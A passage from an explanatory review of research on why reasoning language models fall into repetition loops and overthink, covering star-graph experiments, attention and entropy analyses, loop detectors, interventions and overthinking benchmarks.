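Loops also appeared when the walks contained nothing hard to learn. In another experiment, the teacher chose one of the five branches at random, followed it to the end and started over if it had not reached the goal. The student only had to learn to give each branch a probability of 0.2, and it came close. On the first visit to the root, it gave an average probability of about 0.21 to the branch that a greedy walk later visited most often.

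A lead of one percentage point is harmless if a different branch has it each time. The walk would try the branches in a roughly random order and find the goal after about five attempts on average. But the trained model's errors persisted. The same branch was the most probable on 80.46% of consecutive visits to the root, compared with the 20% expected if the errors were independent. Under greedy decoding, the most visited branch in a walk received 11.84 visits on average, and only 44.43% of the walks reached the goal. Pipis and colleagues describe this persistence as a bias of Transformers. The unchanging input probably contributes to it. The edge list, the start and the goal stay the same between visits, so anything in them that favors one branch does so every time.

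Temperature is a much better remedy for this kind of loop. Suppose one branch has a probability of 0.21 and the other four share the rest equally. At temperature 0.2, the model chooses the favoured branch only about 25% of the time, while the hedging student resets 90% of the time. A little randomness is enough to break the repetition when the model's probabilities are nearly right.

A change to the training walks removes these loops. The first choice of branch stays random, but after that each visited branch loses a fixed amount of probability, called the margin, which the unvisited branches share. With a margin of 0.1, a visited branch drops from 0.2 to 0.1 after the first attempt, and each of the other four rises to 0.225. This gap is far larger than the student's errors. The model trained on these walks reached the goal every time under greedy decoding and never visited a branch twice.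 *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (2026) proposes a related change for language models. The method collects repeated passages from a model's own output and trains the model further to make those passages less likely after the text that led to them.

Hedging and persistent errors can also combine to make a known mistake the most probable choice. Pipis and colleagues built a graph with ten branches, on which the teacher takes the correct branch half the time and four of the nine wrong branches with probability 0.125 each. Suppose that the student cannot distinguish the branches until it has followed one to a wrong leaf. It can then identify that branch as one of the teacher's four detours, so it assigns it the teacher's probability of 0.125. It spreads the remaining 0.875 evenly over the other nine branches, which it still cannot distinguish, so each gets about 0.097. Greedy decoding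 therefore picks the branch that has already led to a wrong leaf.

The trained model behaved much like this. On each greedy walk, it visited its most visited branch 16.89 times on average, whereas a perfect student would have gone straight to the goal. Its accuracy was 15.0% under greedy decoding and 79.8% at temperature 1. The calculation may explain these results, but nobody has shown that the trained network divides its probability in exactly this way.

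Reasoning models also return to steps they have already found to be wrong. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examined failed traces on the 2025 AIME and found that a substantial share repeatedly resumed from such a step, under both greedy decoding and top-p sampling. Larger models did this less. The analysis covered only failed traces, so it does not give a rate for all responses. It also does not separate persistent errors from hedging.

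### Two traces from the AIME

Pipis and colleagues looked for the same patterns in traces that OpenThinker3-1.5B generated with greedy decoding. The trace about letter pairs looks like hedging, because repeating the rule for turning a pair into a word is easy, while finding the restriction on which letters can be paired is hard.

To see what the teacher, QwQ-32B, would have done, they cut the trace where the final loop begins and had it continue from there under greedy decoding. Five attempts gave two distinct continuations, neither of which looped. One reached the correct answer, and the other overlooked a case and undercounted. When OpenThinker3-1.5B continued from the same point, all five attempts got stuck.

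In the other trace, the task is to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model correctly works out that the digits in the odd positions must add up to 18, as must those in the even positions. It then sets the last digit aside but still requires the other three digits in even positions to add up to 18. This would make the last digit 0, which is not available. The model identifies the contradiction and starts again, but makes the same mistake and reaches the same contradiction five more times.

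The model eventually escapes by making a new mistake about the total of the digits. It takes 2 as the last digit and looks for three of the remaining digits that add up to 17. It finds all three possibilities, 8 + 6 + 3, 8 + 5 + 4 and 7 + 6 + 4. It only has to count them and move on, but it keeps checking the same sums until it runs out of tokens.

Pipis and colleagues cut this trace in two places. From the first cut, after the first contradiction, all five of the teacher's greedy continuations found the mistake and reached the correct answer. The student's continuations repeated the contradiction two or three more times before finding the mistake, then got stuck later in a case-by-case count. From the second cut, inside the final loop, all of the teacher's continuations also got stuck.

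They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at each cut and asked GPT-5 whether each one made progress. Progress meant reaching a key insight in the letter problem, correcting the mistake at the first cut of the divisibility problem, and finishing the count for the last digit 2 at its second cut. The table shows how many of the 50 continuations made progress.

| Where the trace was cut | Student, T = 0.7 | Teacher, T = 0.7 | Student, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 1 |
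|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs, start of the final loop | 1 | 34 | 8 | 32 |
| Divisibility by 22, first contradiction | 19 | 50 | 21 | 48 |
| Divisibility by 22, final loop | 10 | 34 | 27 | 42 |

The letter problem fits the hedging account best. The student almost never finds a useful next step at temperature 0.7, and raising the temperature to 1 helps only a little, which is expected if the student gives that step very little probability. The first cut of the divisibility problem fits the idea of a persistent small error less well, because the teacher corrected the mistake in nearly every sample and the student in fewer than half. That difference is much larger than the one-point lead that causes loops in the graph. Pipis and colleagues consider this case closer to their combined experiment. In the last row, progress means only leaving the loop, since the count relies on the false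 total and could not have led to the right answer.

These tests compare the two models on identical text, unlike a comparison of looping rates. But they cover only three points in two traces from one student, and GPT-5 judged the continuations. They also measure only the probability of making progress. Proposition 3.1 compares that probability with the probability of going back, and nobody has measured both in a real trace. Measuring both would be difficult because steps in natural language are hard to sort into a fixed list of alternatives.

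### From the graph to language models

A step in a reasoning trace usually takes many tokens, but each node in the graph is a single token. Pipis and colleagues argue that Proposition 3.1 carries over because training that maximises the probability of each token also maximises the probability of a whole passage. This is a reasonable argument about what the student learns, but greedy decoding compares single tokens rather than passages. Suppose a student assigns a probability of 0.14 to each of five next steps, all beginning with "Let", and 0.3 to "Wait". "Let" then has a probability of 0.7, so the student moves forward and chooses between the five steps only later. The loop in the graph depends on each branch starting with a different token, and it is not clear how often real alternatives do.

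The star graph's difficulty may also be unusual. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) showed that models of the same general type can solve the original star task with different supervision. It traced the difficulty to the task's simplicity, which leaves no smaller steps to learn on the way to the solution. *The Belief State Transformer* avoids the problem by also training the model to predict backward from the end of a sequence. Most mathematical arguments can be broken into smaller steps, so the five-branch graph may exaggerate how often ordinary training fails to teach the next one. This objection does not apply to the experiment with smaller models, which used a version of the task that a 12-layer model learns easily. That experiment is also the more relevant comparison for a 1.5-billion-parameter student of a 32-billion-parameter teacher.

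Some loops do not involve a hard step. When the Phi-4 reasoning models get stuck after finding an answer, they often keep writing that they will now present it in plain text. They fail to stop, which requires no mathematical insight. They could still have learned this step badly, but difficulty in the ordinary sense does not explain the loop.

Pipis and colleagues' explanation requires both training text that contains steps back and a network that has learned other steps badly. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes how earlier research on repetition tended to emphasise one or the other. Research on training text found that GPT-2 models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetition, and experiments that blocked attention to repeated words during training supported a causal link. Research on the network has identified circuits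 that copy earlier passages. But nobody has compared the two explanations across a broad set of independently trained models.

*When Clipping Reverses Correction* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that a learning error can cause loops in a language model. It studies self-distillation, in which a model (the student) learns from a copy of itself (the teacher), and compares pairs of training runs that differ only in whether the objective is clipped. Clipping limits how much some tokens contribute to the training signal. If it limits the tokens that would end a repetition but not the one that continues it, training should in theory make the student less likely than the teacher to stop repeating. The clipped runs produced between 26 and 381 terminal loops in each phase of training, while the unclipped runs never produced more than two. Because the error comes from a flawed objective rather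 than a hard step, the experiment supports the general link between learning errors and loops but not the hedging mechanism.

Once a loop is under way, even a good teacher model tends to continue it. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes the text and a separate teacher model supplies the training signal for each token. They cut repetitive student responses 200 tokens after the repetition began and had the teacher, Qwen3-8B, continue each one under greedy decoding. It continued the loop in 93% of cases. QwQ-32B had escaped from the letter-pair loop, but Pipis and colleagues cut that trace just as the final loop began. The length of the repetition before the cut probably explains much of the difference, although the teachers and loops also differed.

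A perfect copy of the teacher would also get stuck on such text, but it would rarely write that text in the first place. Close agreement with the teacher is therefore not enough to prevent loops. During the training that Yu and colleagues studied, the share of repetitive responses to a fixed set of prompts rose from 16.8% to 48.4%. Inside a loop, the student and the teacher predicted nearly the same next token, so the student got almost no training signal to stop. Learning errors explain how a student enters a loop better than why it stays there. To explain why it stays, Duan and colleagues point to the model's attention to earlier text, and Pipis and colleagues point to its growing confidence as the repetition continues.

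## What changes inside the model when a loop sets in

Duan and colleagues print a trace in which Qwen3-32B gets stuck on a puzzle it has already solved. Twelve people make statements about one another, and the task is to say who is telling the truth and who is lying. Two assignments fit all the statements, one with five truth-tellers and one with four, and the model finds both. It then reasons that such puzzles usually have only one solution, so it must have made a mistake. It finds none, writes that it is at a loss and proposes another approach, which leads back to the same two assignments. Eventually it repeats the same block of sentences word for word.

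The trace has three stages: an impasse, a semantic loop and a verbatim loop. Duan and colleagues looked for the same stages in the internal states of two other models, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B.

### From an impasse to a semantic loop

Shortly before a trace starts to loop verbatim, many of its sentences begin with words like "But", "Wait" and "Maybe". The reasoning could go in several directions at these points, so the next-token distribution has high entropy. Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping responses with 50 that did not loop. They counted these words and measured the model's attention to them, meaning the weight it gave them when computing each new token. Both the count and the attention peaked just before the verbatim repetition began.

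Duan and colleagues conclude that this shift in attention triggers the loop, but their comparison cannot establish that. The model will give these words more total attention in a passage that contains more of them, even if each word gets its usual share. The model may also write "Wait" more often because it is already stuck. Testing the claim would require removing or replacing the words and checking whether the loop still starts, which Duan and colleagues did not do.

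Duan and colleagues tracked the semantic loop by drawing what they call a reasoning graph. At every token, each layer of the network produces a hidden state, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. They averaged the final layer's hidden states over each sentence to get one point per sentence, then used a clustering algorithm to sort the points into 200 groups. Each group is a node of the graph, and each step from one sentence to the next is an edge. In a verbatim loop, the trace keeps returning to the same few nodes. In the published examples, it starts doing so well before the wording repeats. One group from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B contains sentences about thinking differently, looking at the equation differently, or checking whether the problem has been misread.

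Other groups have less in common. One contains both "This seems like a complex problem" and "Wait, but that's not helpful", which are similar in tone but express different ideas. When a trace returns to the same node, the model may therefore be making the same kind of remark without repeating the same step. The published graphs also show only a handful of traces, all of which ended in a loop. They make it plausible that meaning repeats before wording does, but they do not show how often a model returns to the same ideas and then recovers.

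Semantic repetition is common in failed traces. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, 83% of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's failed AIME traces kept resuming from a refuted step under greedy decoding, and 48% did so with top-p sampling. For the 7B model, the figures were 52% and 38%. These traces count even if no wording repeats, and not every semantic loop becomes verbatim. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) classifies a trace as a persistent loop only if its wording keeps recurring and it runs to the token limit, and classifies endless reconsideration in new wording as excessive reflection.

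### Entropy collapse

When the wording starts to repeat, the entropy of the next-token distribution drops sharply towards zero, while in responses that do not loop it keeps fluctuating. Duan and colleagues found this drop in both models, in loops of digits and loops of sentences.

Pipis and colleagues describe a more gradual change. In the two AIME traces from OpenThinker3-1.5B, the probability of the top token still varied normally when the final loop began, then rose towards 1 as the loop continued. Part of the difference may come from where each group places the start of a loop. Pipis and colleagues also averaged their curve over 200 tokens, which would smooth out a sudden jump.

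Because of the collapse, random sampling can end a loop fairly easily early on but hardly ever later. Suppose a loop repeats a 50-token sentence and the model gives each repeated token a probability of 0.99. At temperature 1, it would repeat the sentence exactly about 61% of the time, and ten times in a row only 0.7% of the time. If the probability per token rises to 0.9999, the chance of ten exact repeats in a row rises to 95%.

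The hidden states also barely change from one cycle to the next. Duan and colleagues compared the states at the same token in successive cycles, for example at a "But" that opens a paragraph. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, rose to nearly 1, and the distance between the vectors fell to almost zero. Some similarity is expected, because the token and the text just before it are the same in every cycle. But if the states barely differ, the model has almost no basis for producing a different next step.

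Duan and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, or probes, to distinguish the hidden states of a loop from those of normal reasoning. Every probe was more than 99% accurate on both models. This shows that the states differ, but not that the difference causes the loop. Even a short program can tell repeated text from new text, so a classifier should be able to do so from states computed from that text. A loop also produces many nearly identical states. If cycles of the same loop appeared in both the training and test data, a probe could score well just by recognising near-copies of states it was trained on.

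### Loops of digits

A model can enter a numerical loop without first getting stuck in its reasoning. According to Duan and colleagues, these loops usually start in long calculations whose correct result is repetitive, such as a decimal expansion with a long run of zeros. The repeated digits soon fill the recent text, and the model continues the pattern.

In one example, the open model gpt-oss-20B was asked for 1 ÷ 193 to 250 decimal places. The digits repeat every 192 places. The model worked through the division step by step and correctly found that the remainder returned to 1 at step 192. When it wrote out the result, it fell into a cycle of about 25 digits and never stopped. It had already solved the hard part of the problem, so badly learned reasoning steps do not explain this loop well. Copying a long sequence of digits accurately is a different skill, and some repetition in the output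 would have been correct. This helps explain why base models, which seldom write "Wait", loop on digits about as often as reasoning models.

### V-shaped attention

A loop of either kind persists, Duan and colleagues argue, because of the way models distribute their attention. A Transformer has many attention heads, each of which combines information from earlier tokens. At position $t$, a head computes a query $q_t$ and compares it with a key $k_i$ for each token $i$ it can see:

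$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_i \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i$$

The weights $\alpha_{t,i}$ add up to 1, $d$ is the length of the vectors, and the output $o_t$ is a weighted average of the values $v_i$, which carry the information from each token. In both models, most of the weight went to the first few tokens of the text and to the most recent ones, which Duan and colleagues define as the last 128, so the weights form a V when plotted against position.

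The same pattern appears harmlessly in normal text. Once a loop has begun, however, the recent tokens are copies of earlier ones. Their values dominate the output, so the model is more likely to write the same continuation again, which adds another copy. Duan and colleagues found that attention to the repeated text increased as the loop continued.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, offer a mathematical argument for why this state is stable. Many current models encode positions so that the score between a query and a key depends on the distance between the two tokens, not on where they stand in the text. If the text repeats every $P$ tokens, then $q_t \approx q_{t-P}$ and $k_i \approx k_{i-P}$. Moving both tokens back by $P$ leaves the distance unchanged, so the score $s$ barely changes either:

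$$s_{t,i} \approx s_{t-P,\,i-P}$$

Each head then processes the newest copy as it processed the one before, so the output is nearly the same. This explains why a loop persists but not why it starts. The argument holds only when the heads already attend mainly to repeated text, because the distance to everything before the loop keeps growing.

A preference for recent tokens also cannot explain every loop. If a cycle is several hundred tokens long, the last 128 tokens contain no earlier copy of what comes next, so the model has to find that copy further back. Earlier research identified attention heads that can do this, called induction heads. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. Duan and colleagues mention induction heads but did not test how much they contribute.

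### Why repetition makes more repetition likely

Pipis and colleagues tested whether a model could learn from its training data to continue loops. They used their star-graph puzzle again, but made one in every thousand training examples a walk that only alternated between the start and the root.

Training on the looping examples hardly affected the model's behavior on a first visit to the root. But as a walk kept resetting, the probability of another reset rose towards 1. In a model trained without the looping examples, that probability stayed roughly constant or fell, depending on whether the training walks included wrong branches. When they didn't, the looping examples raised the average number of resets per walk from about 6 to about 34 at temperature 0.2 and halved accuracy to about 10%.

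A calculation shows why so few examples are enough. An ordinary walk moves from the start to the root with probability 0.7 and resets from the root with probability 0.3, so it completes a full cycle with probability 0.21. A looping walk does so every time. Each cycle therefore multiplies the odds that the current walk is a looping one by about 4.8. A model that weighed this evidence perfectly would predict the following resets:

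| Visit to the root | Chance that the walk is a looping one | Probability of a reset |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.1% | 0.30 |
| 5th | 42% | 0.60 |
| 6th | 78% | 0.84 |
| 7th | 94% | 0.96 |
| 8th | 99% | 0.99 |

The growing confidence is reasonable given the training data, because nearly all walks that have reset seven times in a row are looping ones. Pipis and colleagues suggest that language models learn the same pattern in pretraining from occasional documents that repeat some text many times. The trained Transformer does not always match the ideal calculation, though. In the version of the puzzle where the teacher chooses branches at random, the effect appeared only once 1% of the training walks were loops. The calculation does not predict this, because five visits in a row to the same branch are about as improbable by chance as five resets.

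The experiment also limits what V-shaped attention can explain. The model trained without looping examples was also a Transformer, and its context also filled with repeated steps, but it did not become more likely to reset. So repeated text in the context does not make every Transformer more likely to repeat it. The model has to have learned that repetition tends to continue. A language model may use attention to apply this pattern, but nobody has checked whether the small model's attention has the same V shape.

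### Predicting a loop before it starts

If a semantic loop precedes the verbatim one, a program that monitors the hidden states might detect the semantic loop before the text starts to repeat. Duan and colleagues built such a detector for statement loops but left out numerical loops, because repeated digits are often a legitimate part of a calculation.

The detector takes the average final-layer hidden state $h_i$ of each sentence and applies the linear probe, which gives a score $x_i = w^\top h_i + b$. A positive score means that the state resembles a loop. Single sentences are unreliable, so the detector adds up the evidence with the cumulative sum (CUSUM) method, a standard tool for noticing when a process has changed:

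$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

Here $r$ is the average score in responses that do not loop. The sum $S_i$ rises when a score is above $r$ and falls when it is below, but never drops below zero. The detector gives a warning when $S_i$ stays above a threshold for $p$ sentences in a row, with $p$ between 3 and 5 depending on the model. The threshold is 1.2 to 1.5 times the highest value of $S_i$ in a calibration set of normal responses.

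If six sentences score +2, −3, +1, +1, +1 and +1 relative to $r$, the sum runs 2, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. With a threshold of 1.5 and $p = 3$, the detector does not respond to the spike at the first sentence and gives a warning at the sixth.

Duan and colleagues tested the detector on LoopBench under greedy decoding, with equal numbers of looping and normal responses. The lead time is the average distance between the warning and the start of verbatim repetition, counting only loops the detector caught early.

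| Model | Loops caught early | False alarms | Lead (sentences) | Lead (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74% | 24% | 44 | 1,664 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 76% | 34% | 46 | 1,872 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 76% | 28% | 49 | 1,865 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72% | 30% | 37 | 1,306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 30% | 45 | 1,815 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76% | 32% | 51 | 1,751 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 74% | 28% | 41 | 1,421 |
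| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 72% | 26% | 42 | 1,456 |

When the detector did not require several sentences in a row, it caught 72% to 86% of loops early but gave false alarms on 40% to 62% of normal responses.

The lead times suggest that something in the model changes long before the wording repeats. The false alarm rate, which Duan and colleagues call low, would be a serious problem in ordinary use because few responses loop. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B loops in 6.7% of its responses on the 2025 AIME. At that rate, a detector that performed as well as on LoopBench would give about 50 correct early warnings and 224 false ones in 1,000 responses.

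The false alarm rate of 24% to 34% is also surprisingly high given how Duan and colleagues set the detector's threshold. They calibrated it on 50 normal responses per model and set it above the highest value among them. If the normal test responses were of the same kind, a new one should exceed that highest value only about 2% of the time, and the threshold even less often. Duan and colleagues do not explain the difference. If the reported rate is accurate, many traces enter a state that looks like the approach to a loop and then get out of it.

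### Interventions that test the cause

Duan and colleagues tried to end loops by inserting a sentence that told the model to conclude and give its answer. When they inserted it after three repeats of a statement loop, between 58% and 82% of the traces finished their reasoning within 4,000 tokens, depending on the model. When they inserted it at the early warning instead, the range rose to 66% to 88%, a gain of one to four traces out of 50 for each model. The test does not show whether the answers were right. It is also weak evidence about attention, since an instruction to conclude could work for other reasons.

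*LoopGuard* intervenes more directly, by removing repeated text from the model's key-value cache. The cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the model can no longer attend to the removed text. The program monitors recent output for three signs of a loop: few distinct tokens, text that compresses unusually well, and a long run of tokens with very high probability. It removes the repeated passage if enough of these signs appear together and either the model has stopped producing anything new or the end of the text has begun to repeat. It keeps the beginning of the prompt, a sparse sample of the older text and the rest of the recent text.

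Xu and colleagues report that removing the repeated text from the context lowered the looping rate by more than 90 percentage points on their own set of prompts, which is also called LoopBench but is unrelated to the one by Duan and colleagues. This is better evidence than the probes that repeated text in the context keeps a loop going, because the researchers tested the effect of removing it. But the prompts asked for structured data from long news articles or for endless cycles of drafting and correcting, and the tests used greedy decoding and a limit of 2,500 tokens. A long reasoning trace may respond differently.

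Xu and colleagues also say that the cache itself stabilises loops. This can be true only when the cache is incomplete, because a full cache saves the model from recomputing keys and values without changing its output. To save memory, some programs keep only the tokens that have received the most attention. In a loop, these are increasingly the repeated tokens, so the program may discard text that could have helped the model leave the loop.

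Lazaridis and colleagues reduced looping in four models by editing the networks directly. In Gemma 4 E2B, reversing the output of a single neuron removed every detected loop on the prompts they had used to choose that neuron. The larger models needed different edits, involving up to 1,062 neurons in the 31B model. On new prompts and random seeds, the edits cut loops across the four models from 46 to 12 in 384 runs.

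These edits show that particular components influence looping, but Lazaridis and colleagues do not claim to have found a general loop circuit. For some models, random edits of the same size worked about as well as the chosen ones. When the researchers repeated the search on six other looping traces per model, the layer with the strongest effect never matched the one they had originally selected. Even within E2B, the layers that most influenced the next repeated token were not the ones where edits best prevented loops. The edits also did not end the semantic loops of the two larger models at longer token limits.

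## Repeated self-checking and overthinking

DeepSeek saw R1-Zero reconsider its own work more often as training went on. Three experts chose ten words that signal reconsideration, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the total count of these words rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. DeepSeek takes this as a sign that the model learned different forms of reflection at different stages. But the responses were also getting longer, which raises the count of almost any word, and DeepSeek doubled the token limit at step 8,200, around the time of the surge.

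Accuracy improved over the same period, mostly on hard problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5, R1-Zero's accuracy at level 5 rose from about 55% to 90%. At levels 1 to 3, accuracy reached 90% to 95% early and stayed there. The extra checking may have helped with the hard problems, but there were few errors left to correct on the easy ones. DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 still overthinks some simpler questions, though the model generally uses fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones.

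### When another check helps

Another check can correct a wrong answer, but it can also replace a right one. Suppose the current answer is right with probability $c$. If it is wrong, the check corrects it with probability $d$. If it is right, the check spoils it with probability $f$. The expected change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-c)\,d - c\,f$$

With $d = 0.3$ and $f = 0.02$, a check raises accuracy by about 11 percentage points when $c = 0.6$ and lowers it by about 1.4 points when $c = 0.98$. Checking can therefore help on hard questions and do slight harm on easy ones. Repeating the same check also helps less each time, because it tends to miss the same mistakes.

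A model would need some estimate of these probabilities to stop at the right moment, and the usual training does little to teach it to make one. A plain outcome reward is the same whether a trace stops at the right answer or checks it ten more times. Distillation teaches a student to stop where its teacher stopped, even if the student is more likely than the teacher to have made a mistake.

A model's statements of confidence are also unreliable. R1 often states that a step is correct and then examines it again, and Marjanović and colleagues conclude that its statements of confidence do not reflect real monitoring of its progress. When asked how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half that much white, R1 finds the answer, 3, almost at once, then checks several times whether "half that much" could refer to something else. Marjanović and colleagues call this rumination.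 They divide R1's traces into a statement of the problem, a first full attempt, a series of reconsiderations and a final decision. In 400 traces from four kinds of task, the statement of the problem was about the same length in each kind, and the reconsiderations accounted for most of the difference in total length.

Rechecking can also introduce new errors. In another of their examples, R1 has to count the ways to seat eight people at a round table if three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, sit together. It first treats the three as a block and gets 720, the correct answer. It then fixes Pierre's seat, places the other two on either side of him and gets 240, which counts only the arrangements with Pierre in the middle. R1 doesn't identify this error and alternates between the two answers. By the 20th reconsideration, it has a third answer, 480.

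### Counting the wasted tokens

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, made the first detailed study of overthinking in reasoning models. When they asked for the sum of 2 and 3, reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens on average as conventional models. One response from QwQ-32B-Preview reached the answer 13 times. It stated the sum, broke the addition into smaller steps, counted objects, subtracted to check, solved an equation, converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals, and considered modular arithmetic. It repeated several of these methods.

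Chen and colleagues count every part of a response that explicitly gives an answer as a separate solution. Their main measure, outcome efficiency, is the share of tokens that a response uses up to its first correct answer:

$$E = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n}{n}, \qquad e_k = \begin{cases} F_k / L_k & \text{if response } k \text{ contains a correct answer} \\ 0 & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

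Here $n$ is the number of questions, $L_k$ is the length of response $k$ in tokens and $F_k$ is the number of tokens up to its first correct answer. In the example, the first solution takes 39 of the 901 tokens, so outcome efficiency is 4.3%.

A second measure, process efficiency, is the share of tokens in solutions that use a new method, whether or not the answer is correct. GPT-4o sorted the 13 solutions into seven methods. Together, the first solutions to use each method contain 323 tokens, or 35.8% of the response.

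The table gives the averages for ASDIV, a set of elementary-school word problems, and MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is a conventional model.

| Test set | Model | Accuracy | Solutions | Tokens | Outcome efficiency | Process efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 95.6% | 1.0 | 166 | 95.6% | 100% |
| ASDIV | QwQ-32B-Preview | 96.9% | 3.5 | 742 | 41.9% | 66.5% |
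| ASDIV | DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1% | 4.5 | 845 | 45.9% | 64.3% |
| MATH500 | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 75.4% | 1.0 | 553 | 75.4% | 100% |
| MATH500 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 93.0% | 3.2 | 2,408 | 52.3% | 71.2% |
| MATH500 | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 4.3 | 2,704 | 51.0% | 66.2% |

The reasoning models use four to just over five times as many tokens as Llama on both test sets. On MATH500, their accuracy is about 18 to 21 points higher, though the extra tokens may not account for the whole gain because the models also differ in other ways. On ASDIV, where there is little room for improvement, the extra tokens clearly help little, as accuracy is only about 1.5 points higher.

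In more than 92% of responses that contained the right answer, the first solution was already right. The second solution often checked the first by the same method, while the third was more likely to use a new one. New methods became rarer from the fourth solution on.

However, outcome efficiency counts every token after the first correct answer as wasted, even though the model has no answer key to confirm that answer. Up to 8% of the responses that reached the right answer did so only after a wrong first solution, and a model that always stopped after one solution would have gotten those wrong. The measure also mixes efficiency with accuracy, because a response that never reaches the right answer scores zero. A model that always gives exactly one solution therefore has an outcome efficiency equal to its accuracy, as Llama does in the table.

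A measure of waste alone would also favour models that never reason at length. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) therefore tests for both overthinking on simple questions and underthinking on harder ones. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-8B answered 95.9% of the simple questions correctly but 14.0% of the harder ones. The benchmark combines the two results with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low, so Qwen3-8B scored 24.5 out of 100.

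Whether repetition is worse on easy or hard problems also depends on how it is measured. Chen and colleagues counted solutions and found that R1 gave an average of 4.6 on levels 1 and 2 of MATH500, compared with 3.9 on levels 4 and 5, even though its responses to the harder problems were longer. Marjanović and colleagues measured the proportion of repeated five-word sequences and found that it increased with difficulty. Both findings can be true because R1 can quickly reach the answer to an easy problem again by another route, while on a hard one it may return to the same step many times without reaching an answer.

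Most of this evidence comes from mathematics. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts for "Find the Time 1000 Days Later"?* (2025) extends the measurements to simple questions from other domains, and initially defines overthinking by response length alone. Length is easy to measure in any domain, but it doesn't show whether a check was useful.

### Questions with a missing premise

If a question cannot be answered, the only useful result of reasoning is to discover this. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, tested whether models stop once they have done so. They define a missing-premise question as one that has exactly one valid answer with all its premises, but not once an essential premise is gone. They made such questions in three ways:

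- writing 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b)
- pairing 300 elementary word problems with questions that belonged to other problems
- removing an essential condition from 582 problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 58 problems in MATH500

When they asked R1 for the value of *a*, with no other information, it generated thousands of tokens and answered 2.

The GSM8K results are the most informative because each incomplete question has a complete counterpart. The last column gives the share of incomplete questions for which the model pointed out the missing information and either asked for it or declined to answer. GPT-4o judged the responses.

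| Model | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, premise missing | Pointed out the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 148 | 131 | 53.8% |
| OpenAI o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The first three models, all non-reasoning, wrote slightly less when a premise was missing. The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much, and most of them were less likely to point out the gap. Fan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models lack critical thinking, but o1 is an exception. It pointed out the gap more often than any other model in the table, though it too wrote more than twice as much as on complete questions. The non-reasoning models also missed the gap about half the time, so their short responses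 were not always good. Results for two other reasoning models, S1.1-32B and QwQ-32B, look less reliable because their published lengths for complete questions are identical, which suggests a copying error.

A model can overthink even if it wasn't trained with RL itself. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned from R1's traces, wrote about ten times as much on incomplete questions as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a conventional model from the same series. Fan and colleagues also report from a separate experiment that distillation passes on this kind of overthinking.

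According to Fan and colleagues, reasoning models often recognise early in the trace that something is missing. They then doubt this conclusion, reread the question and guess what the user might have meant. The difficulty is therefore often in acting on the gap rather than finding it. RL on problems with known answers may contribute, since a rollout could not earn DeepSeek's accuracy reward for mathematics by concluding that a problem had no solution. Fan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

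R1 can give up in other settings, but it takes many tokens to do so. Marjanović and colleagues gave it 100 factual questions, each with an irrelevant passage that did not contain the answer. It responded with some form of "I don't know" in 94% of cases, almost the same rate as DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. But R1's responses averaged 1,311 tokens, compared with 199 when the passage contained the answer.

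### Does extra length cause errors?

Long traces are more often wrong, but the correlation alone does not show that length causes errors, because hard problems produce both long traces and errors. On the 2024 AIME, MATH500 and GSM8K, R1's wrong traces were longer on average than its right ones and contained somewhat more repeated wording. These averages pool problems of different difficulty, so they cannot show whether length itself contributes to the errors.

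Marjanović and colleagues also ran a better test, comparing traces for the same problem. They sampled 50 traces from R1 for each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME and sorted each problem's traces into five groups by length. On several problems, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. The same pattern appeared when they rescaled the lengths within each problem and averaged over all 30. Multiplication gave a similar result for numbers of 7 to 11 digits. R1 always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed with more than 12, whatever the trace length. In a preliminary test of two later models, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, they again found a length at which accuracy was highest.

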